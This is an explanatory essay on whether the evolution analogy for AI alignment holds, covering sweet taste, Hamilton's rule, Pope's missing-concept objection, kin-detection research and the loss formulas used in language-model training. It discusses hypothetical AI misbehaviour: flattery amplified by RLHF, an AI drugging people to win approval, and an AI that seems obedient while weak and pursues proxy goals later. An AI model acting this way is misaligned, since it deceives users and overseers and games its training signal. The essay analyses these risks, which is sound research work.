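# Does training AI on human data break the analogy with evolved human tastes?

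## Sweet taste, genetic fitness and how language models are trained

The evolution analogy is an argument about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will come to want. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on the most genes, yet people today want ice cream, music and contraception, and hardly any of them care how many copies of their genes exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers, that AI training will produce the same kind of mismatch between what was selected for and what the resulting system wants. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit, and Soares is its president. A frequent objection is that AI models, unlike early humans, learn from human writing and human judgments, and so pick up the concepts their makers hope they will care about.

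### Sugar and sucralose

Sucralose is an artificial sweetener made from sugar. It tastes roughly 600 times as sweet as sugar but supplies almost no calories, because the body absorbs little of it and breaks down even less. People buy it for the taste alone. For our ancestors, sweetness usually came with calories, because the sweet things in their world were mostly ripe fruit and honey. People who sought out calories were more likely to survive and raise children.

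The *training target* is what a selection or training process rewards, as distinct from what the resulting creature or model wants. A *proxy* is something that accompanied the target during training but can later occur without it, as sweetness can occur without calories. A *substitute*, such as sucralose, satisfies the proxy but not the target.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses squirrels to explain why selection produced a taste for sugar and not a wish to be well nourished. Squirrels survive the winter by burying nuts, but they do it on instinct, plausibly without any idea that the nuts will be food later. (The few studies on the subject suggest that they fail to recover upwards of 70 percent of what they hide.) A squirrel that buried nuts as part of a plan to have offspring would need a brain with concepts of winter, eating and mating,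 and squirrels had to survive winters long before any such brain existed.

On this account, human taste has a similar history. Our ancestors had to eat before they were intelligent. Linking the taste of sugar to the brain's existing reward system was a small genetic change, and it worked. A creature that wanted nutrition itself would have needed genes for a concept of health, more genes for knowing which flavours go with healthy food, and still more to connect that knowledge to appetite.

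Flavour tracked nutrition and nutrition tracked reproduction, and either link can break without the other. Sucralose and ice cream often appear together in the argument, but they don't show quite the same thing. Sucralose breaks the first link because it tastes sweet without supplying the calories of sugar. It may do no damage to the second, since a dieter who picks it over sugar avoids calories that might do harm, though its effect on appetite has to be tested by experiment. Ice cream keeps the first link but can break the second, because it supplies plenty of calories to people who mostly have enough.

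### Inclusive genetic fitness

The last link in that chain has a technical name. Inclusive genetic fitness is a measure of how well an organism spreads its genes, counting both its own offspring and its effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton published the idea in 1964, to explain why animals sometimes help their kin at a cost to themselves. Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which selection favours such help:

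*r* × *B* > *C*

*C* is the cost to the helper, measured in offspring it doesn't have as a result. *B* is the benefit to the relative, measured in extra offspring. *r* is relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative carries a copy of the same gene inherited from a recent common ancestor. It is 0.5 for a full sibling, 0.25 for a half-sibling and 0.125 for a first cousin.

Suppose a woman dies saving three siblings from drowning, and all four could have expected the same number of children. If that number is counted as 1, she loses 1 and the weighted benefit is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so selection favours the sacrifice. Counting actual children gives the same answer. If each of the four would have had two, she gives up two children who would each carry half her genes and saves six nieces and nephews who would each carry a quarter. If she saved only two siblings, the loss and the benefit would be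 equal. The story goes that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, asked whether he would die for a brother, said no, but that he would for two brothers or eight cousins.

People jump into a river to save a sibling because they love them, not because they have done this sum. That love is the *motive*, meaning the consideration that steers what a creature does, including in situations unlike those that shaped it. Fitness is a score that a biologist can work out afterwards.

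Soares illustrates the difference with thought experiments in *humans aren't fitness maximizers*. In one, someone offers to replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that serves the same evolutionary function better, through cold calculation. A creature that wanted fitness would accept. In another, someone offers to kill the person and rebuild their atoms into a machine that spreads the person's genes as hard as those atoms can. A fitness maximiser would consider this about the best offer imaginable, while nearly everyone else would be horrified. Soares also argues in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the podcast *Clearer Thinking*, that people who cared about reproduction itself would compete to donate to sperm and egg banks as hard as they compete over higher education.

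People do love their children, as Soares grants, but the love doesn't follow the genes. Parents would go on loving a child who somehow moved to a silicon body. Most evolutionary psychologists would agree. They have described people as having specialised adaptations for food, mates, kin and so on, with no single drive for fitness, since Leda Cosmides and John Tooby recast the field in the late 1980s. Soares separates this claim from a bolder one, that a future run by an AI which cared about goodness only as much as humans care about fitness would not be good. He calls the modest claim "hopefully uncontroversial" and says there is more room for argument about the bolder one.

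### The argument of chapter 4

The bolder claim is the business of the book's fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For". Set out as premises, its argument runs roughly like this:

1. Natural selection favoured one thing in our ancestors, the spread of their genes.
2. The people who resulted want other things, such as sweetness, sex and company, which went along with spreading genes in the ancestral environment.
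3. The gap did little harm until people had the intelligence and technology to make new options for themselves, and then they made sucralose and contraceptives.
4. Training an AI is like natural selection in the respect that matters: it strengthens whatever internal machinery produces well-scoring behaviour, whatever that machinery turns out to aim at.
5. So an AI trained to be helpful will come to want things that merely went along with helpfulness in training, and if it becomes powerful enough it will make its own substitutes for helpfulness.

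The parts correspond as follows.

| Part of the argument | Humans | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Natural selection | Training, mainly by gradient descent |
| What the process alters | A genome of about 3 billion DNA bases | Every weight in the network |
| Training target | Inclusive genetic fitness | High scores, for instance for answers that people approve of |
| What the result wants | Sweet taste | A learned preference, for instance for approval |
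| Substitute | Sucralose | Not yet known |

One candidate for the bottom right-hand corner comes from AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), which describes an AI that is trained on people's approval of its outputs and later finds it can get more approval by drugging them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something stranger and less recognisable. They also see a mild forerunner in sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with people even when this is inaccurate or against their interests. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they attribute sycophancy to ambiguous training data. "Do what helps the user" and "do what makes the user say it helped" fit the same record of approving clicks, and a simple impulse to flatter may have been easier to learn.

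The third premise is meant to explain why training wouldn't simply tune out the wrong wants, a question listed in the book's *Resources for Chapter 4*. The book argues that the wrong wants do no worse while training lasts. Soares illustrates this to *Clearer Thinking* with two rival theories of early humans, one that they cared about reproduction and the other that they cared about things that happened to lead to it. Both theories predict that cleverer humans will have more surviving children on the savanna, and their predictions differ only once somebody invents birth control. Soares therefore thinks good behaviour from today's models is no evidence either way. That seems right about behaviour in the situations developers train for, but the pessimist then needs other evidence, which Soares looks for in the odd cases where models misbehave.

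The ice cream example also involves a claim about prediction. In an interview quoted in Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Yudkowsky says that people evolved to want strawberries, honey and freshly killed gazelle, and that ice cream then came along and suited their taste buds better than any of these. *And it was surprisingly good* recounts a version in which aliens who have studied human evolution closely could work out that people would like something fatty, sweet and salty. They might guess bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but they would not guess ice cream.

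The book concludes from this that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict", and that an AI that seems obedient while it is weak may later invent its "own sucralose version of subservience". The economist Robin Hanson quotes both phrases in a hostile review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). Falk Lieder, commenting under a repost of the review, thinks that even the human fondness for sucralose was predictable in kind. He argues that any creature with limited brainpower needs quick detectors for useful things like food, that these detectors will check only a few features, and that something new with those features will set them off. Erich Grunewald replied that this explanation works for sweeteners but much less well for poetry or monasticism. If Lieder is right, wants still drift from their targets, but a designer could hope to predict some of the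 drift.

*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* summarises the argument as relying on the only known case of a process that created general intelligence, which is human evolution. One case can show that an outcome is possible, but showing that it is normal requires explaining why it happened and whether the same causes are present in AI training. This is why so much of the dispute is about the fourth premise. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, for example, argues that training a model for a task is closer to what a breeder does than to raw natural selection.

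Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that natural selection and gradient descent differ. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* points out that selection had to fit everything it built into about 750 megabytes of DNA, a lot of it repetitive junk. Gradient descent adjusts every number in the network directly, and can take in more from a thousand batches of text than selection writes into genes over a thousand generations. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this makes AI harder to aim, not easier. With so little room in the genome, building a creature that was a real friend was a compact way to get one that looked like a friend. Gradient descent has room for endless patterns of friendly talk, so it is under less pressure to produce a real friend.

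### How a language model is made

Whether any of this applies to language models depends on what training does. Training includes several procedures, which use human data in different ways or hardly use it at all.

A language model is a large network of simple calculations, governed by billions or trillions of numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish. They are improved by a method called gradient descent. A computer runs a batch of examples through the network and measures the error. It then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced that error, adjusts all the weights slightly to match, and moves on to the next batch. Engineers write the code for this procedure but do not choose the weights, and nobody can tell from the finished weights what the model will do. This is what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by saying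 that AIs are "grown" and not crafted.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model is given a stretch of text and must predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The text is mostly human writing, such as Wikipedia articles and chat-room conversations. Yudkowsky and Soares stress in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* that the model has to predict what a particular writer will say at a particular point, not what people tend to say on average. To predict well, it must learn a great deal about the things people write about, including health, kindness and fairness. Early models such as GPT-2 had only this stage of training. Such a model can continue a document plausibly, but it may well respond to a question with more questions.

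Later stages, known together as post-training, turn this predictor into an assistant. The simplest uses example answers. People write out the kind of reply they would like to see, and the model trains on those replies much as it trained on everything else, by predicting them token by token. This too is human data, in far smaller amounts and chosen with a purpose. (Developers can also have an existing model write the examples, in which case the human contribution is a step further back.)

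In the next stage, the model produces two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Developers can't pay people to judge every answer the model gives during training, so they use the collected choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. The reward model then scores the main model's answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The main model writes the answers itself, so the human data at this stage consist entirely of judgments about them. It learns from those judgments only indirectly, because it is trained to satisfy the reward model's estimate of what people would prefer. That estimate is a proxy, as sweetness is in the sucralose example, and it is part of the training process whatever the model itself wants.

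A fourth method replaces most of the human judges with an AI model that compares answers using a list of principles. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced a version in 2022 called constitutional AI. Developers write the principles, and the model learned from human text what words like "harmful" and "honest" mean, but the model makes the individual judgments.

Human data matter least in reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. The model works through a mathematics problem, and a program compares its final answer with the correct one. If they match, training strengthens the kind of reasoning that led there. Programming tasks work similarly, with automatic tests instead of an answer key. People design the checks, but a computer can both generate the problems and mark the answers, and no person judges the answers. This is perhaps the training stage most like natural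 selection, because only the outcome counts. However, the model starts with human concepts learned in pretraining, whereas ancestral humans had no comparable concepts of genetic fitness.

The two camps agree on much of this. In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that such training does incline a model to care about the ideas it learns from people, but not by enough to help. They compare it to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which improves the odds astronomically but still leaves them hopeless. The two camps disagree about how much having a concept of something helps to produce a desire for it. Pope's missing-concept argument is that evolution failed to make humans want fitness because they had no concept of fitness to attach the desire to, and that AI training does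 not face this obstacle. The culture reply is that humans did learn concepts of health and goodness from their culture and still seek sweetness without sugar, so having the concept is not enough.

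## Why humans could not be given fitness as a goal

The missing-concept argument relies on a point that Yudkowsky himself had made years earlier. *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) observes that no human had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. The idea of natural selection is less than two centuries old, and fitness is the subtler concept. People can easily mistake it, for example, for the number of genes that one creature shares with another. By that measure, humans should make great sacrifices for chimpanzees, with whom they share 95 percent of their genes by the essay's figure. Fitness depends instead on shared variation within a species.

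Yudkowsky wanted to know why natural selection had not produced creatures that cared only about fitness. He thinks such a creature is possible in principle. It wouldn't need to feel hunger, because it would know that starving creatures have no offspring. It would be born knowing that fatty food usually helps, but would give it up on learning that this had changed, and it would never have invented condoms.

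His explanation is mostly about the order of events. Like the squirrels that bury nuts without planning for winter, our ancestors had to survive long before they could think far ahead, and for millions of years they learned from rewards such as sweetness. When they began to reason, they reasoned about how to get what already felt rewarding. Replacing all those rewards with one explicit goal would have meant redesigning the brain, but natural selection works by small changes to what is already there.

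The goal would also have been of little use to anyone who didn't know how to achieve it. Only in the last century did biologists work out some of the main causes of reproductive success, such as the exchange of favours between non-relatives. Yudkowsky thinks a creature that aimed at fitness without this knowledge "would fall flat on its face".

### The argument in premises

In 2007, then, the missing concept was one part of a longer explanation. Quintin Pope, at the time a doctoral student in computer science, made it the main part and turned it against the analogy. He did so in a comment on Soares's essay about fitness maximisers and again in his 2023 objections to Yudkowsky. His argument runs roughly as follows:

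1. A creature can want a thing for its own sake only if its mind has some concept of that thing.
2. No ancestral human had a concept of inclusive genetic fitness.
3. Natural selection never acted on wants directly. It altered genes, the genes set up the brain's rewards and its way of learning, and wants then formed during a lifetime.
4. So selection could favour rewards that led people to want things they had concepts of, such as food and children. It could never favour a reward for leading them to want fitness.
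5. It would take an enormous coincidence for those same rewards to produce a desire for fitness in people who learn the concept today.
6. A language model will have concepts of what people value while training is still going on, and gradient descent acts directly on the network that does the model's thinking and choosing.
7. So the fact that humans don't want fitness is almost no evidence that AI training will miss its target.

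Pope compares natural selection's task to landing a plane at a particular airport when one can only shape the fuselage before take-off and doesn't know where the airport is. The unknown location stands for the absence of the concept of fitness from ancestral minds, and the lack of controls after take-off stands for a second difficulty, that genes have to do their work before the brain has learned anything. For AI, learning from human text only addresses the first difficulty. Whether training can target a concept that the model already has depends on how the training works.

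Pope gives two further reasons for thinking that fitness was an especially hard target. First, differences in fitness take a generation or more to appear, so any reward for fitness would come too rarely and too late to teach an individual much. Second, every brain starts afresh and learns from the world it is born into, whereas the analogy treats modern people as ancestors moved to a new setting. A deployed model keeps its trained weights, so Pope would expect two brains that learned in different worlds to differ more than one trained model does between two settings. He explains the human taste for ice cream the same way.

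One commenter replied that gradient descent can't adjust values separately either. Like natural selection, it makes whatever small changes improve the score, regardless of how they do so. The commenter also doubted that our ancestors lacked related concepts, since they surely had some notion of having many descendants or a powerful family. Pope agreed that they had these notions, but not the concept of fitness itself, and added that people do tend to value things their ancestors had concepts of more than they value fitness.

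### Grandchildren

Another commenter on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, tested Pope's claim using the example of grandchildren. Ancestral humans presumably knew what a grandchild was, and the number of one's surviving grandchildren is a far better guide to fitness than the sweetness of one's food. If selection failed to give people fitness as a goal only because they lacked the concept, it should have made them want grandchildren above everything else.

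Evolution did not give humans fitness as a goal. The commenter finds it slightly nicer to picture a couple of grandchildren than none, and worse to picture a hundred. On an ordinary day, wanting to read books influences the commenter's behaviour far more than any thought of descendants. Yet someone who replaced all such motives with the single goal of having as many grandchildren as possible would have more of them, certainly today and probably in the ancestral environment too.

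A defender of a version of the missing-concept argument replied to the commenter by listing what selection would have needed. Some people would have had to want the thing, plan for it and carry out their plans, and the plans would have had to work better than ordinary appetites did. Genes would also have had to affect how inclined people were to do all this. Nobody got as far as wanting fitness. People may have wanted grandchildren but failed at a later step, perhaps because those who planned so far ahead overthought things and died. The defender conceded that on this reading the missing-concept argument fits the evidence but doesn't necessarily explain it better than its rivals.

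That is a large concession, because there are several other possible explanations. Working out how a friendship within the tribe will affect one's number of grandchildren takes thought that an ancestor could have spent on something more urgent. Ancestors may also not have been clever enough to plan that far ahead. Selection mostly adapts existing machinery. And genes affect goals by such a complicated route that there may be no small mutation that strengthens one goal without changing the others. The commenter who raised the objection expects the first problem to affect AI models too and the second to affect them less as they improve, and wouldn't be surprised if the third also affected them. Only the last problem looks clearly less serious for AI, because there are fewer steps between a weight and a concept than between a gene and a thought.

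Soares grants that no small change to human psychology would raise fitness dramatically, because selection would already have made it. So an overriding desire for grandchildren either was out of reach of small mutations or would not have raised fitness dramatically. Neither possibility depends on people lacking the concept of fitness. That lack explains why nobody wanted fitness as such, but not why the desire for descendants, which people could and did have, is only one desire among many.

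### Did people want progeny all along?

Jacob Cannell thinks this understates how much people have wanted descendants. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he points to the old nobility's preoccupation with bloodlines and notes that "be fruitful and multiply" is an old idea. He later gave the example of a Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin. The Sumerian could not have known Hamilton's concept of inclusive fitness, but Cannell considers it pedantic to require that.

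His larger claim is that humans have reproduced very successfully. He estimates that there are more than ten thousand times as many humans as one would expect of a typical great ape species. If intelligence tended to stop species from reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that died out this way, and nobody has found any. He doesn't think people who choose not to have children undermine his claim, because selection works on variation between individuals. If motives other than wanting descendants too often failed to produce them, the genes of people who deliberately set out to have descendants would become more common.

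His critics answered that selection favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool, not large populations, and one of them described a gene that would spread while shrinking the population. Suppose that every organism in a species leaves one surviving offspring on average, and that gene A raises this to 1.05 for its carriers. Suppose also that A harms every organism, carrier or not, and that the harm grows as the gene spreads, until each organism leaves 0.2 fewer offspring when all of them have it. Carriers do better than non-carriers at every stage, so A takes over. Each organism then leaves 0.85 offspring, and the species shrinks by 15 percent a generation. Most people today knowingly pass up easy opportunities to increase their genes' share of the gene pool.

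Cannell replied that selection also acts on larger groups, and that humans are a success on any reasonable measure. They probably are, but we would also expect a population of eight billion from a species that wanted food, sex, company and children and then invented farming. The size of the population shows that human motives have served reproduction well so far, but it is little evidence that reproduction was people's goal.

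Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like systems learn, tried to sort out the disagreement by separating four claims about a system and its training target:

- The system won't necessarily want the target. Byrnes thinks everyone accepts this, and that humans and fitness are an example.
- The system can't possibly want the target. Almost nobody believes this.
- If nobody takes special precautions, the system will probably fail at the target catastrophically. Byrnes guesses that Soares would put the chance for advanced AI at 90 percent or so. He refuses to give a number himself until someone tells him what the learning algorithm is, and he doesn't think evolution resembles AI training closely enough to supply one.
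- If the system wants something close to the target, it will go on achieving the target. Byrnes thinks this may hold for some pairs of want and target and fails spectacularly for others, with more room for failure the more power the system has to remake the world.

The Sumerian falls under the last of these. His motive is about as close to fitness as one could hope for, but it might not be close enough. If his descendants one day copy their minds into computers, they may love their families as much as he did but have no DNA. Cannell objected that this hasn't happened and so isn't evidence. He also suggested that DNA stored and copied inside a simulation might count.

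Byrnes had an answer to that suggestion which seems to me the most useful point in the exchange.

The history of life so far fits a process that rewards only copies of physical DNA equally as well as one that also rewards accurate simulations of DNA, or anything else that does the same job. We therefore can't determine from the past which of these was the training target. A future of uploaded minds would be a total failure if only physical DNA counted, but a triumph under a broader target.

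### What genes can and cannot point to

The other difficulty is that genes have no access to what a brain learns, which would be true even if every ancestor had understood fitness perfectly. Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued this in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He starts with an AI that somebody wants to value trees. The trained network will contain a concept of a tree, but nobody can know before training where it will be or what form it will take, so nobody can write a program in advance that looks inside the network and counts the trees it represents.

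Turner thinks the genome has the same problem with the brain. A child learns the concept of death, and it probably doesn't form at a predictable place among the neurons, so genes can't wire the brain to feel fear at the thought of death. The same goes for thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner or somebody's higher status. Genes can use sensory signals, though, because the cells that carry them from the eye are in predictable places. They could build a crude detector for cute faces, for example, and connect it to reward.

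Turner doubts that concepts settle in roughly the same place in everyone, after the brain areas that detect edges and shapes, because people blind from birth develop very different functional areas. A circuit connected to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in them, so they would lack whatever concern for others the circuit normally produces, but blind people do care about others. Turner put the chance that evolution had found some other way around this problem at under 4 percent, raised his estimate to 8 percent after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later cut it to 3 percent.

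Several commenters thought he had overlooked how evolution works around the problem. An inborn circuit only has to respond to something that accompanies the right thing at the right stage of learning, so it doesn't have to contain a concept. For a newly hatched chick, a large moving object nearby is nearly always a parent. The circuit makes the chick follow it, the chick learns what its parent looks like, and the learned concept takes over. This also explains why a chick will sometimes imprint on a human or a glider. Others pointed to signals from inside the body. People have to learn what a weapon is, but the sight of a stranger holding one sets off a much older fear response, and the brain learns to take that response into account when planning.

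Turner replied that imprinting relies on direct sensory input, so it is no exception to his rule. He asked for evidence that the bodily signals give genes access to abstract concepts, and the discussion produced little. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because on both accounts genes attach motives to cues, and learned concepts become motivating through those cues.

### Siblings

Siblings make a better test than fitness or death. Ancestral humans presumably had the concept of a sibling, and selection would have strongly favoured treating siblings differently, since helping them spreads shared genes and having children with them produces less healthy offspring. If a missing concept were the only obstacle, these motives could attach to the concept of a sibling. But if genes can only work through cues, the motives should follow the cues, even when people know the cues are wrong.

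In 1891 the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an aversion to sex with each other, whether or not they are related. The best-known evidence comes from the Israeli kibbutzim, collective communities that for decades raised children in groups of the same age, who slept in a communal house. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 married couples from 211 kibbutzim. As Shor and Simchai (2009) recount in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, only 14 of the couples, or half of one percent, came from the same peer group, and none of those had been together throughout their first six years. Shepher had calculated that about 4 percent would be normal for small groups.

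Marriage records are a poor measure of feeling, though, because most people from the kibbutzim went into the army after school and met other partners there. Shor and Simchai therefore interviewed 60 adults from 22 kibbutzim about how they had felt towards the peers they grew up with. Just over half recalled some attraction to at least one of them, 43 percent recalled indifference, and only two described aversion. Many said they had held back for fear of damaging the group.

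Shor (2015) acknowledges in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* that the interviews had no comparison group, so they can't show whether attraction to peers was weaker than attraction to other people. Shor also cites a 1985 reanalysis by Hartung, who found that the marriage rates Shepher reported were close to what one would expect given the other partners available. A 2012 survey of 49 people by Lieberman and Lobel found that men were less attracted to female peers the longer they had lived with them, while women were more attracted to male peers the longer they had lived with them.

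The anthropologist Arthur Wolf studied a larger sample in Taiwan, more than 14,000 marriages in a region where some families adopted a young girl and raised her as their son's future wife. Couples who first met at their wedding had 25 percent more children than couples who grew up together, who divorced two and a half times as often. But the girls may have resented how their adoptive families treated them, and the couples who grew up together still had more than four children on average. Rantala and Marcinkowska (2011) reviewed the research and judged that early association doesn't abolish desire and that the human evidence is fairly weak.

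The strongest evidence for cues comes from ordinary families. *The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) surveyed more than 600 people about their siblings. It predicted that the brain estimates relatedness from two cues. The first is seeing one's own mother care for the sibling as a newborn, which only an older child can do. The second is the number of years the two lived together before adulthood, which a younger child has to rely on. The paper also argued that nobody could learn these cues from experience alone, because the brain would already have to know who its relatives are to find out which cues go with relatedness.

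The researchers measured altruism by asking 154 young people how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. Other groups rated their disgust at the idea of sex with a sibling or ranked the wrongness of incest between other people. Longer shared residence predicted more altruism, more disgust and stronger moral disapproval only when the newborn cue was absent.

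The correlations for altruism towards younger siblings show the same pattern. The newborn cue correlated with altruism at 0.32, and still at 0.22 after the researchers controlled for shared residence. Shared residence correlated with altruism at 0.24, which fell to 0.04 after they controlled for the newborn cue. These effects are modest, and the data can't rule out an unidentified cue that correlates closely with the other two. A general effect of family type is less likely, because moral disapproval of incest correlated with years spent with a sibling of the opposite sex but not with one of the same sex.

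The important result for the question about concepts is that shared residence predicted people's feelings about a sibling better than their beliefs about genetic relatedness did. This held even for siblings they believed to be adopted or step-siblings. The newborn cue is harder to separate from belief, because the researchers counted it only if the person was certain of having the same mother as the sibling. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* (2020) likewise found that living together influenced sibling relations more than genetic relatedness did. The results for incest are less consistent. In *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* (2016), years of living with a same-sex sibling predicted disgust and moral judgment, but years with an opposite-sex sibling did not, which is nearly the reverse of the 2007 finding.

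One observation from the kibbutzim might suggest that the concept of a sibling contributes to the aversion to incest. People felt far more negative about sex with a sibling than with a peer, although they had spent much more time with their peers. Shor takes this as evidence that social rules explain the aversion better than closeness alone. But it also fits the model of Lieberman and colleagues, since children don't normally see their own mother nursing a peer. If social rules are responsible, upbringing can attach a motive to a concept without any gene that specifies the concept.

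### Was fitness ever the target?

The writer Kaj Sotala disputes an assumption that both camps share, that evolution selects for fitness. He argues that selection acts on particular traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. In his example, a breeder picks out pale moths, and the gene variant for paleness rises from 60 to 67.5 percent of the relevant gene pool in one generation. One can calculate from these numbers that the variant is fitter than the one for darkness. But the breeder was selecting for pale moths, and it would be odd to say that he was selecting for fitness.

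The traits that natural selection favours keep changing. Dark moths did better in England when soot blackened the cities, and pale ones did better again when the air cleared. Sotala concludes that nobody should have expected humans to want fitness, and that they still want most of what selection did favour, including children. He doesn't accept that contraception changed this, because hunter-gatherers have long limited their families by infanticide, and in a 2022 survey only 22 percent of people neither had children nor wanted any. He thinks that, if anything, an AI that developers train consistently on one thing might hold to it better than humans, because selection favoured many different things in humans.

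A commenter on Sotala's post accepted nearly all the biology but denied that it mattered. Some human drives, such as breathing, more or less prescribe the behaviour. Others, such as curiosity or the fear of death, leave people to work out what to do, and can lead to entirely new behaviour when circumstances change. For example, nobody in the ancestral environment could have set about eradicating smallpox. The commenter argued that the analogy holds as long as AI systems have some open-ended drives, whether or not evolution had a single target. Sotala answered that an ancient listener would easily have understood the wish to end a disease, and that new behaviour from old motives is not much of a departure.

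Another commenter made Soares's point about sperm banks and noted that a few donors have hundreds of children. Sotala replied that the ancestral environment had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured using them.

Sotala's account of how the mismatch arose is surely right, but it should reassure a developer less than Sotala suggests. A developer who rewards helpful answers cares about what the answers do for people, not only about preserving whatever trait produced them. Humans have kept their taste for sweetness, and that taste led them to make sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no calories.

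### The version that survives

Pope goes too far in claiming that people don't want fitness solely because their ancestors lacked the concept. Those ancestors had the concepts of grandchild and sibling, yet selection didn't make grandchildren an overriding aim, and altruism towards siblings seems to depend partly on cues that can override belief. A better version of the argument relies mainly on premise 3. Genes could attach wanting to sensations and other cues but not to a learned concept, so natural selection had to work with proxies whether or not anybody had the concept of fitness. Gradient descent doesn't have this restriction, because it can change the weights that represent a concept after the model has learned it.

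This helps only to a limited extent, as Turner's comparison with the AI that values trees shows. Developers don't know where a model represents a concept such as helpfulness either. They reward the outputs they can observe, much as genes reward sensations, and gradient descent then adjusts the weights that contributed to those outputs. Training can strengthen the model's reliance on its concept of helpfulness if it used that concept to produce a good answer, but will strengthen a proxy if the model used one to reach the same answer.

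## What human data and human labels teach a model

People who reject the evolution analogy often say that developers train AI models directly to do what the developers want. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says evolution instead got people to reproduce through drives such as a liking for sex. He thinks AIs lack such drives and are "just directly being optimized for some aim". Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that no part of the loss function selects directly for moral behaviour. The loss function is the formula for the error that gradient descent reduces, so one way to settle the disagreement is to write out the formula and check whether it contains the developers' aim.

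### Predicting the next token

In pretraining, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, *z*, and converts the scores into probabilities. The loss is low if the token that really came next, *t*, had a high probability:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

loss = −ln *p*ₜ

The loss can also be written as ln Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ) − *z*ₜ. The derivative of the first term with respect to *z*ᵢ is *p*ᵢ, and the second term subtracts 1 only for the token in the text. So the gradient for each score is the predicted probability minus a target of 1 for that token and 0 for every other token.

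Suppose a story contains the words "Maria found a wallet on the bench and returned it", and the network has only three candidates for the word after "and". One step of gradient descent on the scores, with a step size of 1, looks like this:

| Candidate | Score | Probability | Gradient | New score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.36 |
| returned | 1 | 0.24 | −0.76 | 1.76 | 0.55 |
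| sold | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.09 |

The loss falls from 1.41 to 0.60. Real training takes much smaller steps. It works backwards from these gradients to find how much each weight contributed to the loss, then adjusts the weights.

"Returned" was the target only because the author wrote it. In a story about a pickpocket, the author might have written "kept", and the same formula would have made "kept" more likely. To predict well in both stories, a network has to infer from the earlier text what sort of person Maria is, so it learns a good deal about both honesty and dishonesty. Pretraining supervises a model on what people write, and the model learns about what people value because that helps to explain their writing.

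Developers then train the model on example answers, using the same formula but with text chosen because a good assistant would write it. This stage comes closest to showing the model, word by word, conduct that people approve of. But each example contains only the answer, which either a helpful person or a flatterer might have written.

### Scoring whole answers

A reward model learns from comparisons, usually with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives two answers the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

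*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 percent. Training reduces −ln *P* for the answer the rater chose, so the gradient is again the prediction minus the target. If the reward model gave the chosen answer a 60 percent chance, the gradient for that answer's score is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, which raises the score, and the gradient for the rejected answer's score is +0.4, which lowers it. Adding 5 to every score would not change the probabilities or the gradients, because both depend only on the differences between scores.

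Reinforcement learning then pushes the main model towards answers with high scores. Developers often add a penalty for straying too far from the model as it was before this stage. The ideal result has a simple form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analyse in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback):

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(*β* × *r*)

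Here *β* measures how hard training pushes towards reward. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and raters prefer the first 70 percent of the time. The reward model learns to score the first answer higher by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The trained model then gives the first answer 70 percent of the time if *β* is 1, and 93 percent of the time if *β* is 3. Training can therefore turn a moderate preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

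These formulas refer to the text of an answer, the rater's choice and the probabilities the model assigned. None of them has a term for the model's reason for writing the answer, so Harms is right about the loss. Whether this omission matters depends on how many reasons could lead a model to the same answers throughout training.

### The case for dense supervision

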